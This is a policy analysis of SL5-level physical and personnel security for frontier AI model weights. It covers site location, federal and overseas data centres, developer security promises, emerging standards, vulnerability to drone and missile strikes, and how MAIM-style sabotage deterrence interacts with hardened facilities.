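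Military guards take orders from a chain of command with the president at the top, so a president who wanted to misuse the most powerful model in the world would already have troops around it. Myanmar's coup is an extreme example of why it matters whom the guards obey. Private guards don't remove the problem, because they obey a company whose chief executive might also misuse the model.

A better safeguard may be to prevent anyone from using the weights alone, whoever controls the building. Thiergart and colleagues already want two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the top vetting tier. A government that paid for the site's security could ask that the second person come from outside the company, and Congress could require the same when the government runs the project.

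## Where would such a facility have to be, and is anyone building one?

An SL5 facility could be almost anywhere with enough electricity, as long as its owner could guard it and trust the local government. There is no public evidence that one is operating. Since 2025 the US government has offered companies land for AI data centres at nuclear sites and on military bases, but the main attraction of these sites seems to be electricity rather than military protection.

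### What the rules imply about location

Neither RAND's SL5 benchmark nor the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues specifies a location. But to meet their other rules, a company needs land for the outer layers of security, guards who can arrive in time, and vetted staff within reach, which are easier to find in some places than others.

A wide plot gives the guards more time to notice an intruder. It also keeps eavesdroppers further from the machines' radio emissions, though this helps less than one might expect. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Moving the nearest possible listener from 10 metres away to 1 kilometre away therefore weakens what they receive 10,000-fold:

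(1,000 m ÷ 10 m)² = 10,000

The draft requires shielded racks that weaken the same signals by a factor of ten billion. Land can't replace that shielding, and a company that has installed it probably needs only a fairly small plot.

The SCIF rule that responders must arrive within five minutes of an alarm matters more. Suppose they need one minute to set off and another to get from their vehicle to the right room. At 60 kilometres an hour, they can cover 3 kilometres in the remaining three minutes. Few police forces could promise to keep armed officers that close to a data centre at all times, even in a city, so the guards would have to be on site. A company can station its own guards in a desert or a suburb, but reinforcements take longer to reach a remote site, which matters if the attackers are too strong for the guards.

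Keeping the required two people in a Red Zone around the clock takes nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays:

2 places × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours per employee = 8.4

The site also needs escorts for visiting technicians. Few people are needed for these jobs, but in a thinly populated area a company might struggle to replace someone who resigned, since vetting a newcomer can take months.

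Most researchers wouldn't have to live near the chips, because the draft allows connected offices in cities such as San Francisco if the company builds them to the same rules. Engineers could keep working in California instead of moving to North Dakota, which Dean Ball thought they would refuse to do. They would have to leave their phones outside the office.

The need for electricity probably limits where such a facility could go more than any security rule does. The draft's single-site rule for Weight Enclaves concentrates the demand in one place. One data centre planned on federal land in South Carolina is designed for 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few city districts could supply that much to a single customer.

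### Four kinds of site

| Site | Room for outer layers | Guards within five minutes | Vetted staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote commercial campus | Plenty | Yes, if they are based there | Many would have to move | Reinforcements are far away |
| Urban or shared data centre | Little, so walls and shielding do most of the work | Yes, if they are based there | Easiest to find | Neighbours, shared equipment and limited power |
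| Federal or military land | Plenty, sometimes behind an existing gate | Only if they are based near the building | Some people nearby may already have clearances | The landlord has its own priorities |
| Overseas site | Varies | Yes, but under local law | Hardest to vet | The host government |

A remote campus that the developer owns seems the best of these for training. The developer can choose the guards, keep strangers off the site and design the power and cooling to suit the secure area, all without negotiating with a landlord.

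A shared data centre is the worst place for the chips, because another tenant might be a front for a foreign intelligence service and would be entitled to bring in its own equipment. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, suggested that regulators could set baseline standards for sensitive AI projects in shared data centres, covering access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. It acknowledged that these steps wouldn't remove the risks of sharing, and advised companies at least to find out who the other tenants are. A developer could solve much of the problem by renting the whole building, but it would then lose most of the savings from sharing.

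### Could it be abroad?

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four risks of such projects: theft or covert access, foreign jurisdiction, long-term dependency and physical vulnerability.

Jurisdiction is the hardest of these for SL5. A host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and Brookings warns that even close allies' laws don't always match US interests. Guards can't lawfully turn away an official with a valid order. The host state also controls the police, the power grid and building permits, so a company that wanted protection from that state's intelligence service would still depend on that state to operate.

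Building data centres abroad gradually makes a country dependent on the host state. A data centre is expensive and hard to move, so the host could threaten to close it to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but notes that AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. Data centres abroad can also be physically attacked, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

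Brookings wants companies and governments to decide which work can go where, and under what conditions. It doesn't conclude that companies should keep everything at home. Training can happen almost anywhere, while a model that answers users in real time responds faster if it runs near them. A company might therefore train a model in the United States and run it abroad for customers there.

Serving a model abroad means putting a copy of its weights there, where they may be easier to steal. RAND's sealed modules might solve this, but they don't exist yet. Until they do, a company could keep its most sensitive model in its home country and run weaker ones overseas.

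The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, was more favourable to Gulf projects. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington continue to develop secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the US in computing power. A limit on the number of chips could achieve that aim without making the weights any safer from theft.

Brookings' paper is the first in a series and mostly defines the questions, so it doesn't estimate how likely each risk is. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world, helped pay for the project. The draft standard's open question about screening foreign staff applies to foreign offices too. For now, there is little reason to think a company could achieve SL5 overseas against the host government's wishes.

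### Data centres on federal land

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres with their own power supplies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a nuclear history. The department said it aimed to lower energy costs and help power the global AI race. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reported that the department had picked the first three sites to open for bids partly because they could host both data centres and power generation.

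The largest project is at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant that the government still owns. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a $100 billion complex there with a new gas power plant, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In March, the Department of Energy had announced a similar project at Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio. At Savannah River, the department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease (NNSA, 2026).

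The first two deals in the Army's own programme are at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("exchanging land for computing power"), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. The developers get the land for free but pay the full cost of building, running and eventually closing the data centres, and the Army receives computing power in return.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Progress in 2026 |
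|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | $100 billion | Department chose the developer in July |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Lease negotiations announced in July |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | About $2 billion, on 1,384 acres | Army chose the developer conditionally in March; opening planned for fiscal year 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | About $2 billion, on 1,201 acres | Army chose the developer conditionally in March; opening planned for fiscal year 2029 |

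More data centres may be built on military bases. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, reported in June that the Army had received 200 proposals after asking industry for ideas about data centres and other projects. In November, the Army offered 25-year leases on land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Bids are due by 18 January 2027, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. The Air Force has also sought developers for several bases, from New Jersey to Alaska.

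The government is the landlord, but private companies run the data centres and would presumably hire the guards inside, whoever patrols the land outside. The data centres are therefore not military facilities in the sense that a missile field is. Even a large garrison might be of little use in the first five minutes of an attack, because Dugway covers about 800,000 acres and soldiers elsewhere on the base could be most of an hour's drive away.

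The terms of the November offer show that the Army mainly wanted a power supply. It would consider a power plant without a data centre, but it said in its notice that "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army would probably not have made that choice if its main aim had been to protect model weights. Developers must also be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*).

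Federal land also appeals to developers because local leaders may be unable to block a project on a base, as the headline of WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) suggests. Cook cites an August poll in which about three in five US adults opposed new data centres in their area. For a company that has spent years fighting over planning permission, avoiding local vetoes could matter more than the base's physical security.

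Oak Ridge is further evidence that weight security didn't drive the choice of sites. It has decades of experience with nuclear secrets, many workers with security clearances, and armed guards at the Y-12 plant. Yet Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that the Energy Department turned away from the proposals it had invited there and shifted its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

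The Army's one security motive is that, in the longer term, it wants campuses that combine commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. Parts of those campuses would need strict protection for the Army's data, not for a company's weights. A developer could add SL5 protections to a building on a base, just as it could on private land.

### What the developers promise

The leading developers didn't promise SL5 in the frameworks they published in 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 standard to its model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels and differs from RAND's SL3, though the two cover similar attackers. Anthropic meant it to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

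Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale, recommending security in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research and lower levels for less dangerous abilities. These recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* described the company's security controls without linking them to RAND's levels. Companies often revise such documents, and the promises in them are much weaker evidence of actual security than an inspection would be.

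Two outside assessments are pessimistic, but neither is an audit of a named company. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) said in July 2025 that most frontier AI companies remained unprepared for attacks by the most capable states. IST runs the SL5 Task Force, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but it also talks regularly to the people who run security at these companies. IAPS concluded that the AI data centres under construction were "not on track" to be secure against advanced state attackers. Both assessments are consistent with Thiergart's informal estimate that most leading companies were only moving into SL3.

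The companies are at least interested. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, for contributing to the draft standard, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A secret SL5 facility could exist, perhaps inside an intelligence agency. But the standard is still a partial draft, so a company that announced an SL5 site today could not measure it against a complete set of requirements, and no independent body could confirm the claim.

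### Standards and laws in progress

Official work on the subject has sped up since 2025, but none of the published documents specifies how many guards a facility needs or what rating its walls must meet.

Congress came closest with section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text, which orders the Defense Department to develop a physical and cyber security framework for the AI systems it acquires, including their weights. The department must then write the framework into its rules for contractors. The strictest tier must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's legal term for computer systems used for intelligence, military operations and classified information.

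That could turn out weaker than SL5. Some national security systems hold nothing classified, so "similar" protection might fall well short of Top Secret standards. The department must also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework itself. It also covers only systems the department acquires, so it could exclude a company's unreleased internal model, which might be the one a rival most wants.

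President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) took a more voluntary approach. It gave officials until early September to write a roadmap for the government's access to advanced computing. The roadmap was to include commissioning AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if Congress funded them. The memorandum also gave agencies until early October to set up partnerships with "willing" companies. These could include help with vetting staff, threat intelligence and the physical security of data centres, which is much of the government help that SL5 seems to need. Companies can decline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

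The memorandum doesn't define those high security requirements. Some detail may be in a classified annex due at the same time as the roadmap. The order to plan such facilities suggests the government didn't think it had enough of them in June 2026.

Technical standards are advancing separately. The draft on AI data centres that NIST opened for comment in July covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, and the staff to a related project, so it does not yet address whether an AI data centre needs to be fortified.

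RAND has also been working on a standard for SL3. The clearest public sign of its progress is a RAND talk listed on the agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held that month. The agenda also lists a talk on "AI705" by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force. AI705 is a set of additions to ICD 705 for secure work areas and emissions protection at AI data centres. Cosio co-wrote the draft SL5 standard, which had suggested that SL5 might need such additions. If AI705 becomes a full specification, it could answer some of the questions about walls and shielding that the draft leaves open.

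No one in government is clearly in charge of securing these facilities. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), data centres are not federally designated as critical infrastructure, a status that brings security standards and a responsible agency. AI developers therefore have no single office to ask what kind of attack their guards should be able to defeat, whereas nuclear plant operators have had one for decades.

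### Why the work has to start years earlier

The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 depends on when AI systems might automate AI research, because Thiergart and colleagues treat that automation as a primary reason for SL5. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If he is right, companies could need SL5 in 2027 or early 2028, before the Task Force expects it to be available.

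A company could change its rules and cut its network connections within the six months that the Task Force allows for the switch to SL5, but the shielded rooms would have to exist already. The Army's projects give some idea of how long construction takes. If Dugway keeps to its schedule, between two and a half and three and a half years will pass between the Army's choice of a developer and the opening:

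March 2026 to October 2028 = about 30 months

March 2026 to September 2029 = about 42 months

A company that chose a developer in December 2026 and built at the same pace would open between mid-2029 and mid-2030, which is too late for 2028 and might be too late for 2029. The Fort Bliss schedule is much shorter, at 6 to 18 months, so a company that matched it might still open in time. But neither schedule is for a building known to have SL5's shielding, and a first attempt at such an unusual building is likely to run late.

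Construction would also need careful supervision. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) predicts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. If part of a complex that size were to meet SL5, someone would have to vet the workers who built the secure rooms and keep the thousands of others out. A company that decided on SL5 after construction would be too late to vet the builders.

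Vetting can also cause delays, because the company first needs trained investigators, legal advice and possibly an agreement with the government. Clearing people early is a recurring expense, since the top tier needs rescreening every 13 months even if the company hasn't yet switched to SL5.

The extra cost is much smaller than the cost of an SL5 site, because a shielded hall can earn money as an ordinary data centre in the meantime. The company pays early only for the shielding, the vestibules, the space for outer fences and the vetting. Companies may still hesitate to pay for protection they might never use, but leaving it out could be expensive for a long time. A developer that bids in January 2027 without room for an outer fence might still be working around that mistake in 2050, because the Army's new leases would run for 25 years.

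## Would such a facility withstand a military strike?

An SL5 facility probably wouldn't withstand a military strike unless it had protection that SL5 doesn't require. The measures in RAND's benchmarks and in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues mostly keep people, software and signals from getting weights out of a building, but a strike could destroy the building without removing the weights.

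Suppose a company has built a one-gigawatt training campus on flat land in the United States and has put every SL5 measure in place.

| SL5 measure | Against a missile or large drone | If outside power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Armed guards | Can't stop it, though they might catch someone launching a small drone nearby | Still keep intruders out |
| Fences, alarms and vestibules | No effect | Need their own backup supply |
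| Soundproof plasterboard walls | Almost no protection | No effect |
| Shielded racks | Contain radio signals, but aren't armour | No effect |
| Air gap and output caps | No effect | No effect, because the power company's systems are outside the isolated network |
| Staff vetting | Makes it harder for a spy to help plan an attack | Doesn't cover the power company's staff |
| Encryption | Keeps weights on recovered drives unreadable | Keeps stored weights unreadable |

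RAND's eight layers of security don't change this, because they are all layers against theft.

Encryption would matter most after the strike, when the wall of a Red Zone might be breached, its alarms might not work, and firefighters without clearances might be near the racks. The company would have to decide in advance whether its guards should let firefighters in, because RAND ranks security above keeping the system running.

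### Why a gigawatt is hard to hide

Plans for the AI campus that the developer Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, called for eight buildings with about 4 million square feet (372,000 square metres) of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power, on roughly 4 square kilometres of land. The United Arab Emirates originally planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Both plans use between 3 and 6 square kilometres of land per gigawatt.

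No one can conceal a construction site that large. Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than half a metre across, and researchers at Epoch AI have used satellite images to track the growth of AI campuses. Keeping the address secret doesn't help for long either. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the first phase of the UAE campus, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which had not been public.

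The campus also uses an extraordinary amount of electricity for its size:

1.2 GW ÷ 372,000 m² ≈ 3.2 kW per square metre

The campus uses about as much power as an electric kettle running day and night on every square metre of floor. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, which the campus has to remove as fast as it builds up. It therefore needs large transformers and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, and a strike on this equipment could shut the campus down without damaging a Red Zone.

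Repairs could be slow because manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and US buyers in recent years have typically waited two to four years for one. A company without spares could be left unable to power half a million working chips. The supply of grid equipment is also a national concern. In April, President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding the production of goods needed for national defence. They covered grid infrastructure and large energy projects, according to *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026).

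### What happened to Amazon's data centres

The best evidence about strikes on data centres comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's account, quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), drones directly hit two buildings in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain.

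Much of the harm came after the initial impact. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Reuters reported that the impact at one UAE site caused sparks and a fire, and that the power was then shut down (*Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026). Kahn reported that banking and payment services were among those that went down (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

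AWS divides each region into zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power supplies. The zones are far enough apart that a single fire or flood shouldn't affect two of them. On 3 March, two of the three zones in the UAE were significantly impaired, according to The Nation Thailand. The third was working normally, though some services there were indirectly affected. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but less well against an attacker who can choose to hit two zones.

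Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March (The Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*). AWS had moved its operations off the Bahrain facility by early April. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the facility (Morales, 2026, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*).

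On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. It was still working on two others in the UAE. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report, quotes AWS as saying it had "exhausted every option" for restoring data that customers hadn't moved out of Bahrain in time. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes this loss as permanent. Most customers of the UAE region had already recovered by using backups or copying their data elsewhere. AWS gave no completion date for the remaining repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

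The case shows that a few drones can put a modern data centre out of action for a long time. Six months isn't a reliable measure of how long repairs take after a drone strike, though, because the war made repairs dangerous and Bahrain's losses followed several attacks, possibly including cruise missiles.

We can learn less about air defence from the attack. Drones reached two AWS buildings even though the UAE owns American Patriot and THAAD missile-defence systems. But there is no public sign that either building had its own interceptors or jammers, so nobody knows whether these would have stopped the attack.

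These were ordinary cloud data centres, much smaller than a gigawatt campus, and nobody claimed that they met SL5. Meeting it would have meant better-vetted staff, armed guards and shielded racks, which wouldn't have helped much against the drones.

### Concrete, distance and spare parts

The UAE's response gives the clearest public picture of what protecting a large AI campus involves. Six people told Reuters that the country was revising its plans. Sources described air-defence interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, some underground construction, and a network of sites instead of a single campus. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and details were under continuous review.

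Blast-resistant concrete would be most useful against small drones, fragments and near misses, such as the near miss that damaged the building in Bahrain, and much less useful against a direct hit from a large missile. Even a very strong building needs openings for cables and cooling pipes, and the outside equipment they connect to needs protection too.

A wide plot protects a facility well against a truck bomb because the fence keeps the explosives at a distance, but it gives no protection against a weapon that flies over the fence. Under a standard rule of blast engineering, the distance needed for the same peak pressure grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so a bomb eight times as large requires only twice the distance.

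Full backup power is cumbersome at this scale. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of fuel:

1,000,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 6 million litres a day

Running the whole campus without the public grid would take about 6 million litres of fuel a day, or about 200 road tankers. The Army wants its bases to be able to keep power for 14 days without the grid, which for this campus would take 84 million litres. Unlike a hospital's computers, which have to keep running, a training campus may not need this, because it can shut down when power fails and later resume from the last saved copy of the model.

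Spare transformers are probably a better investment. Ten spares at an assumed $10 million each would cost $100 million, or about 0.3% of the $30 billion cost of the UAE campus's 1-gigawatt first phase. They could cut years from a repair if they were stored where the same attack wouldn't reach them.

Little of this appears in the weight-security documents. Spare power comes closest, because the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft adapts includes emergency power controls. Those controls deal with outages but don't require a site to keep running after someone bombs its substation.

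### Could it go underground?

Data centres already operate in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in several countries, but they are much smaller than a gigawatt campus. The operator of one in a former mine at Lefdal, Norway, which is cooled with fjord water, advertises room for more than 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of a gigawatt.

At Abilene's density, a gigawatt needs about 310,000 square metres of floor. With 6-metre ceilings, the company would have to dig out nearly 1.9 million cubic metres, about 13 times the volume of the Olympic ice-hockey hall that Norway blasted into a mountain at Gjøvik. No published estimate gives the cost of doing this for an AI campus, but a rough calculation is possible. If digging and lining the caverns cost $1,000 per cubic metre, the bill would be:

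310,000 m² × 6 m × $1,000 = $1.86 billion

This is only about 6% of the $30 billion for the UAE's first phase. Even if the real figure were three times as high, a government that considered the site vital could still afford to bury it.

Heat is a harder problem. To carry away a gigawatt of heat in water that warms by 10°C, the campus would have to pump about 24 tonnes of water every second:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10°C) ≈ 24,000 kg a second

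Underground computers would still depend on the surface for cooling and power. Their hot water has to go to a river, the sea or cooling towers on the surface. Their electricity also has to come from the surface, unless there is a power station underground, which would produce still more heat.

A company could bury the racks and leave the power and cooling equipment on the surface. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt supports around 500,000 chips, or 7,000 racks of 72. If each rack takes up 3 square metres with its share of the aisles, the racks would need about 21,000 square metres. That is close to the floor area of Cheyenne Mountain, the US military's Cold War command bunker in Colorado. Burying the racks would protect the chips, which account for much of the project's cost, but a strike on the surface equipment could still stop them from working until the company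 repaired it.

Geology and time limit the choice further. AI developers look for places with plenty of electricity, and many of those don't have solid rock close to the surface. Most of the UAE is flat desert. The Straits Times reports that officials there are considering mountain sites for facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's. This suggests that they don't expect to put all 5 gigawatts inside mountains. A long excavation would also delay a project whose chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded the think tank International Data Center Authority, recommends underground construction and bunkers but concedes that they may slow the growth of AI (Kitson, 2026, *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*).

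Burying a site deep underground reduces the number of states that can destroy it, but some may still be able to. In June 2025, the United States bombed Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, and analysts disagreed about how badly the strike had damaged the machinery. Few other countries could have attempted the attack. A buried data centre might therefore be safe from a regional power but still exposed to the most capable states, which SL5 is meant to defend against.

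### One defended zone or many scattered sites?

Paryavi and the UAE's planners draw opposite conclusions from the same war. Paryavi wants Europe to put its data centres in a few heavily secured zones because he considers that more sustainable than scattering them, while the UAE now seems likely to spread its project across the country.

One air-defence system can cover a whole cluster of sites, while ten scattered sites might need ten. But an attack that gets through does more damage to a cluster. Whether to cluster or scatter sites depends on how well the defences work, which planners can't know with much confidence before an attack.

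Scattered sites also have to be far enough apart that the same weapons can't reach them all. AWS's separate zones in the UAE were all within range of the same drones, and its customers recovered by moving to other regions. With the new UAE network, no single strike could knock out all 5 gigawatts, but Iran could still reach every site in the country. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends placing backup systems hundreds of miles away for the most extreme threats, and describes fault-tolerant designs that duplicate everything, including the AI hardware. Fully duplicating a gigawatt campus at the UAE's prices would cost another $30 billion.

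SL5 makes dispersal harder. A company can run copies of a finished model in many places, but the draft's single-site rule for Weight Enclaves makes it hard to split a training run across sites. Ten sites would also need ten sets of guards, shielded rooms and vetted staff. A country that fears missiles more than spies might reasonably disperse its sites anyway and accept that its weights would be easier to steal.

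### Wouldn't a government add air defence anyway?

One could object that no government would leave such a site undefended. If rival states would make stealing a model a top priority, its home government should realise that they might also attack the building that houses it. SL5 facilities might then have air defences in practice, even though no standard links the two.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, France temporarily placed anti-aircraft missiles beside its nuclear reprocessing plant at La Hague. A government can move a missile battery much faster than a company can rebuild a data centre, so a data centre without one today could still get one in a crisis.

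Operators of US nuclear power plants don't have to defend them against an enemy state. The federal government is responsible for that, but it doesn't permanently station missile batteries at the plants. If it treated AI campuses the same way, they would depend on the country's general air defences and the threat of retaliation.

The UAE is the clearest case of a government planning air defences for an AI campus. Three sources told Reuters that the campus's redesign would include drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. But the plan came after Iranian attacks, and none of the reporting connects it to SL5. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the country is also considering underground construction at Dubai's new main airport, so it appears to be protecting valuable infrastructure in general, not just sites that hold model weights.

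There is no comparable public evidence from the United States. Defense.info, a defence commentary website, argued that the Pentagon should apply the thinking behind Golden Dome, its planned national missile shield, to AI data centres, but said the Pentagon had not yet fully done so. In November 2026, five federal departments agreed to coordinate their work against drones. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) quotes officials on protecting the border, military installations and energy infrastructure. The agreement might therefore benefit a data centre on an Army base or next to a power station more than one on private land.

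The Defense Department's counter-drone task force is also responsible for defending critical infrastructure, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. It isn't clear how high a priority AI data centres would be, since they have no category of their own on the federal list. For now, private operators seem to get mostly advice. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with them about physical and digital threats.

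A company can't easily provide the missing defenses itself. US law generally forbids private businesses to jam or shoot down drones, although they can install sensors to detect them. The American Security Project found that a US company operating abroad would depend on the host country, because no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes to privately owned AI infrastructure there.

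Even a good defence can let something through. Suppose that it stops each incoming drone 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that an attacker sends 20:

Chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the defence stops 99% of the drones, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 18%. One drone wouldn't destroy a gigawatt campus, and strong walls could limit the damage. Air defence therefore works best alongside concrete and spare parts. The owner has to plan for these much earlier, because a government could probably send interceptors in time if it waited for a crisis, but it would be too late to bury the building.

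### What a strike would destroy

A strike would mainly destroy computing capacity, which would delay the project. It could also kill technicians and guards, but most researchers would probably be in offices elsewhere, so the project would keep most of its expertise.

The weights would survive a strike if the company had a copy elsewhere. After the loss in Bahrain, AWS couldn't recover data that existed only there. A company that followed SL5's advice to keep very few copies could make the same mistake of keeping them all in one place, and lose a model that cost billions to train. If a strike came during a training run, the company would lose all the work done since it last sent a copy off-site.

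The effect on the project would depend on how much other computing power the company had. A company with five equal campuses would lose 20% of its capacity if one were destroyed. It would struggle to rent a replacement, because about 1% of US data-centre capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. Building a new campus could take years, especially if the company had to wait for electrical transformers.

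The company would lose much more if the destroyed campus were its only SL5 site. It might still have the weights and four other data centres, but none of those centres would be secure enough to use the weights in. It could wait for a new SL5 site while its rivals caught up, or resume work at once in a building where those rivals could steal the weights much more easily.

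## What options would it leave a rival that wanted to stop the project?

A rival could still attack the power grid, pressure suppliers, sabotage equipment outside the fence or openly strike an SL5 site. Spying on the project or sabotaging it from within would be much harder, though probably not impossible. Some researchers worry that this makes SL5 dangerous, because a government that can't quietly slow a project it fears may decide to bomb it instead.

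### What MAIM proposes

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might dominate all the others. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, and a state that expected this would have less reason to try. The three thought MAIM already described relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

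The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a nuclear attack brings nuclear retaliation, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before the feared project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say that it works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly severe measures a state could take. It would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with training data. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. That judgement depends on the gentler measures working, and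 they might not work against a project with SL5 security.

They also wanted companies to protect their weights, mainly from terrorists and other rogue actors. SL3 should already do that, by RAND's definitions. They wanted data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. So they see a conflict between security and stability, although they are warning about hardening in general and don't mention SL5.

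In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5". With weaker security, rivals could see more of the project and disrupt it with cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to resort to strikes. Delaney doesn't endorse MAIM himself. For people who prefer the race, he suggests hardening data centres in advance.

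His advice fits RAND's scale closely. Only SL5 is meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations, and an operation to stop a rival's superintelligence would surely be one of them. A project that stopped at SL4 would therefore be open to the kind of attack that MAIM depends on.

### The ladder at an SL5 site

| Measure | What SL5 makes harder | What the rival could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Hacking the network, planting devices, recruiting staff | Watch from satellites, track purchases, listen to loose talk |
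| Covert sabotage | Running unapproved code, acting alone inside the site | Tamper with chips before delivery, poison data, recruit an insider |
| Open cyberattack | Reaching the isolated network | Attack the electricity grid |
| Deniable physical sabotage | Entering the secure rooms | Damage power lines, substations or outdoor cooling |
| Open strike | Almost nothing | Hit any part of the site |

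Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions also includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a huge area. He thinks actions become much less likely as they become more severe. SL5 includes bodyguards for important staff but no protection against nuclear weapons.

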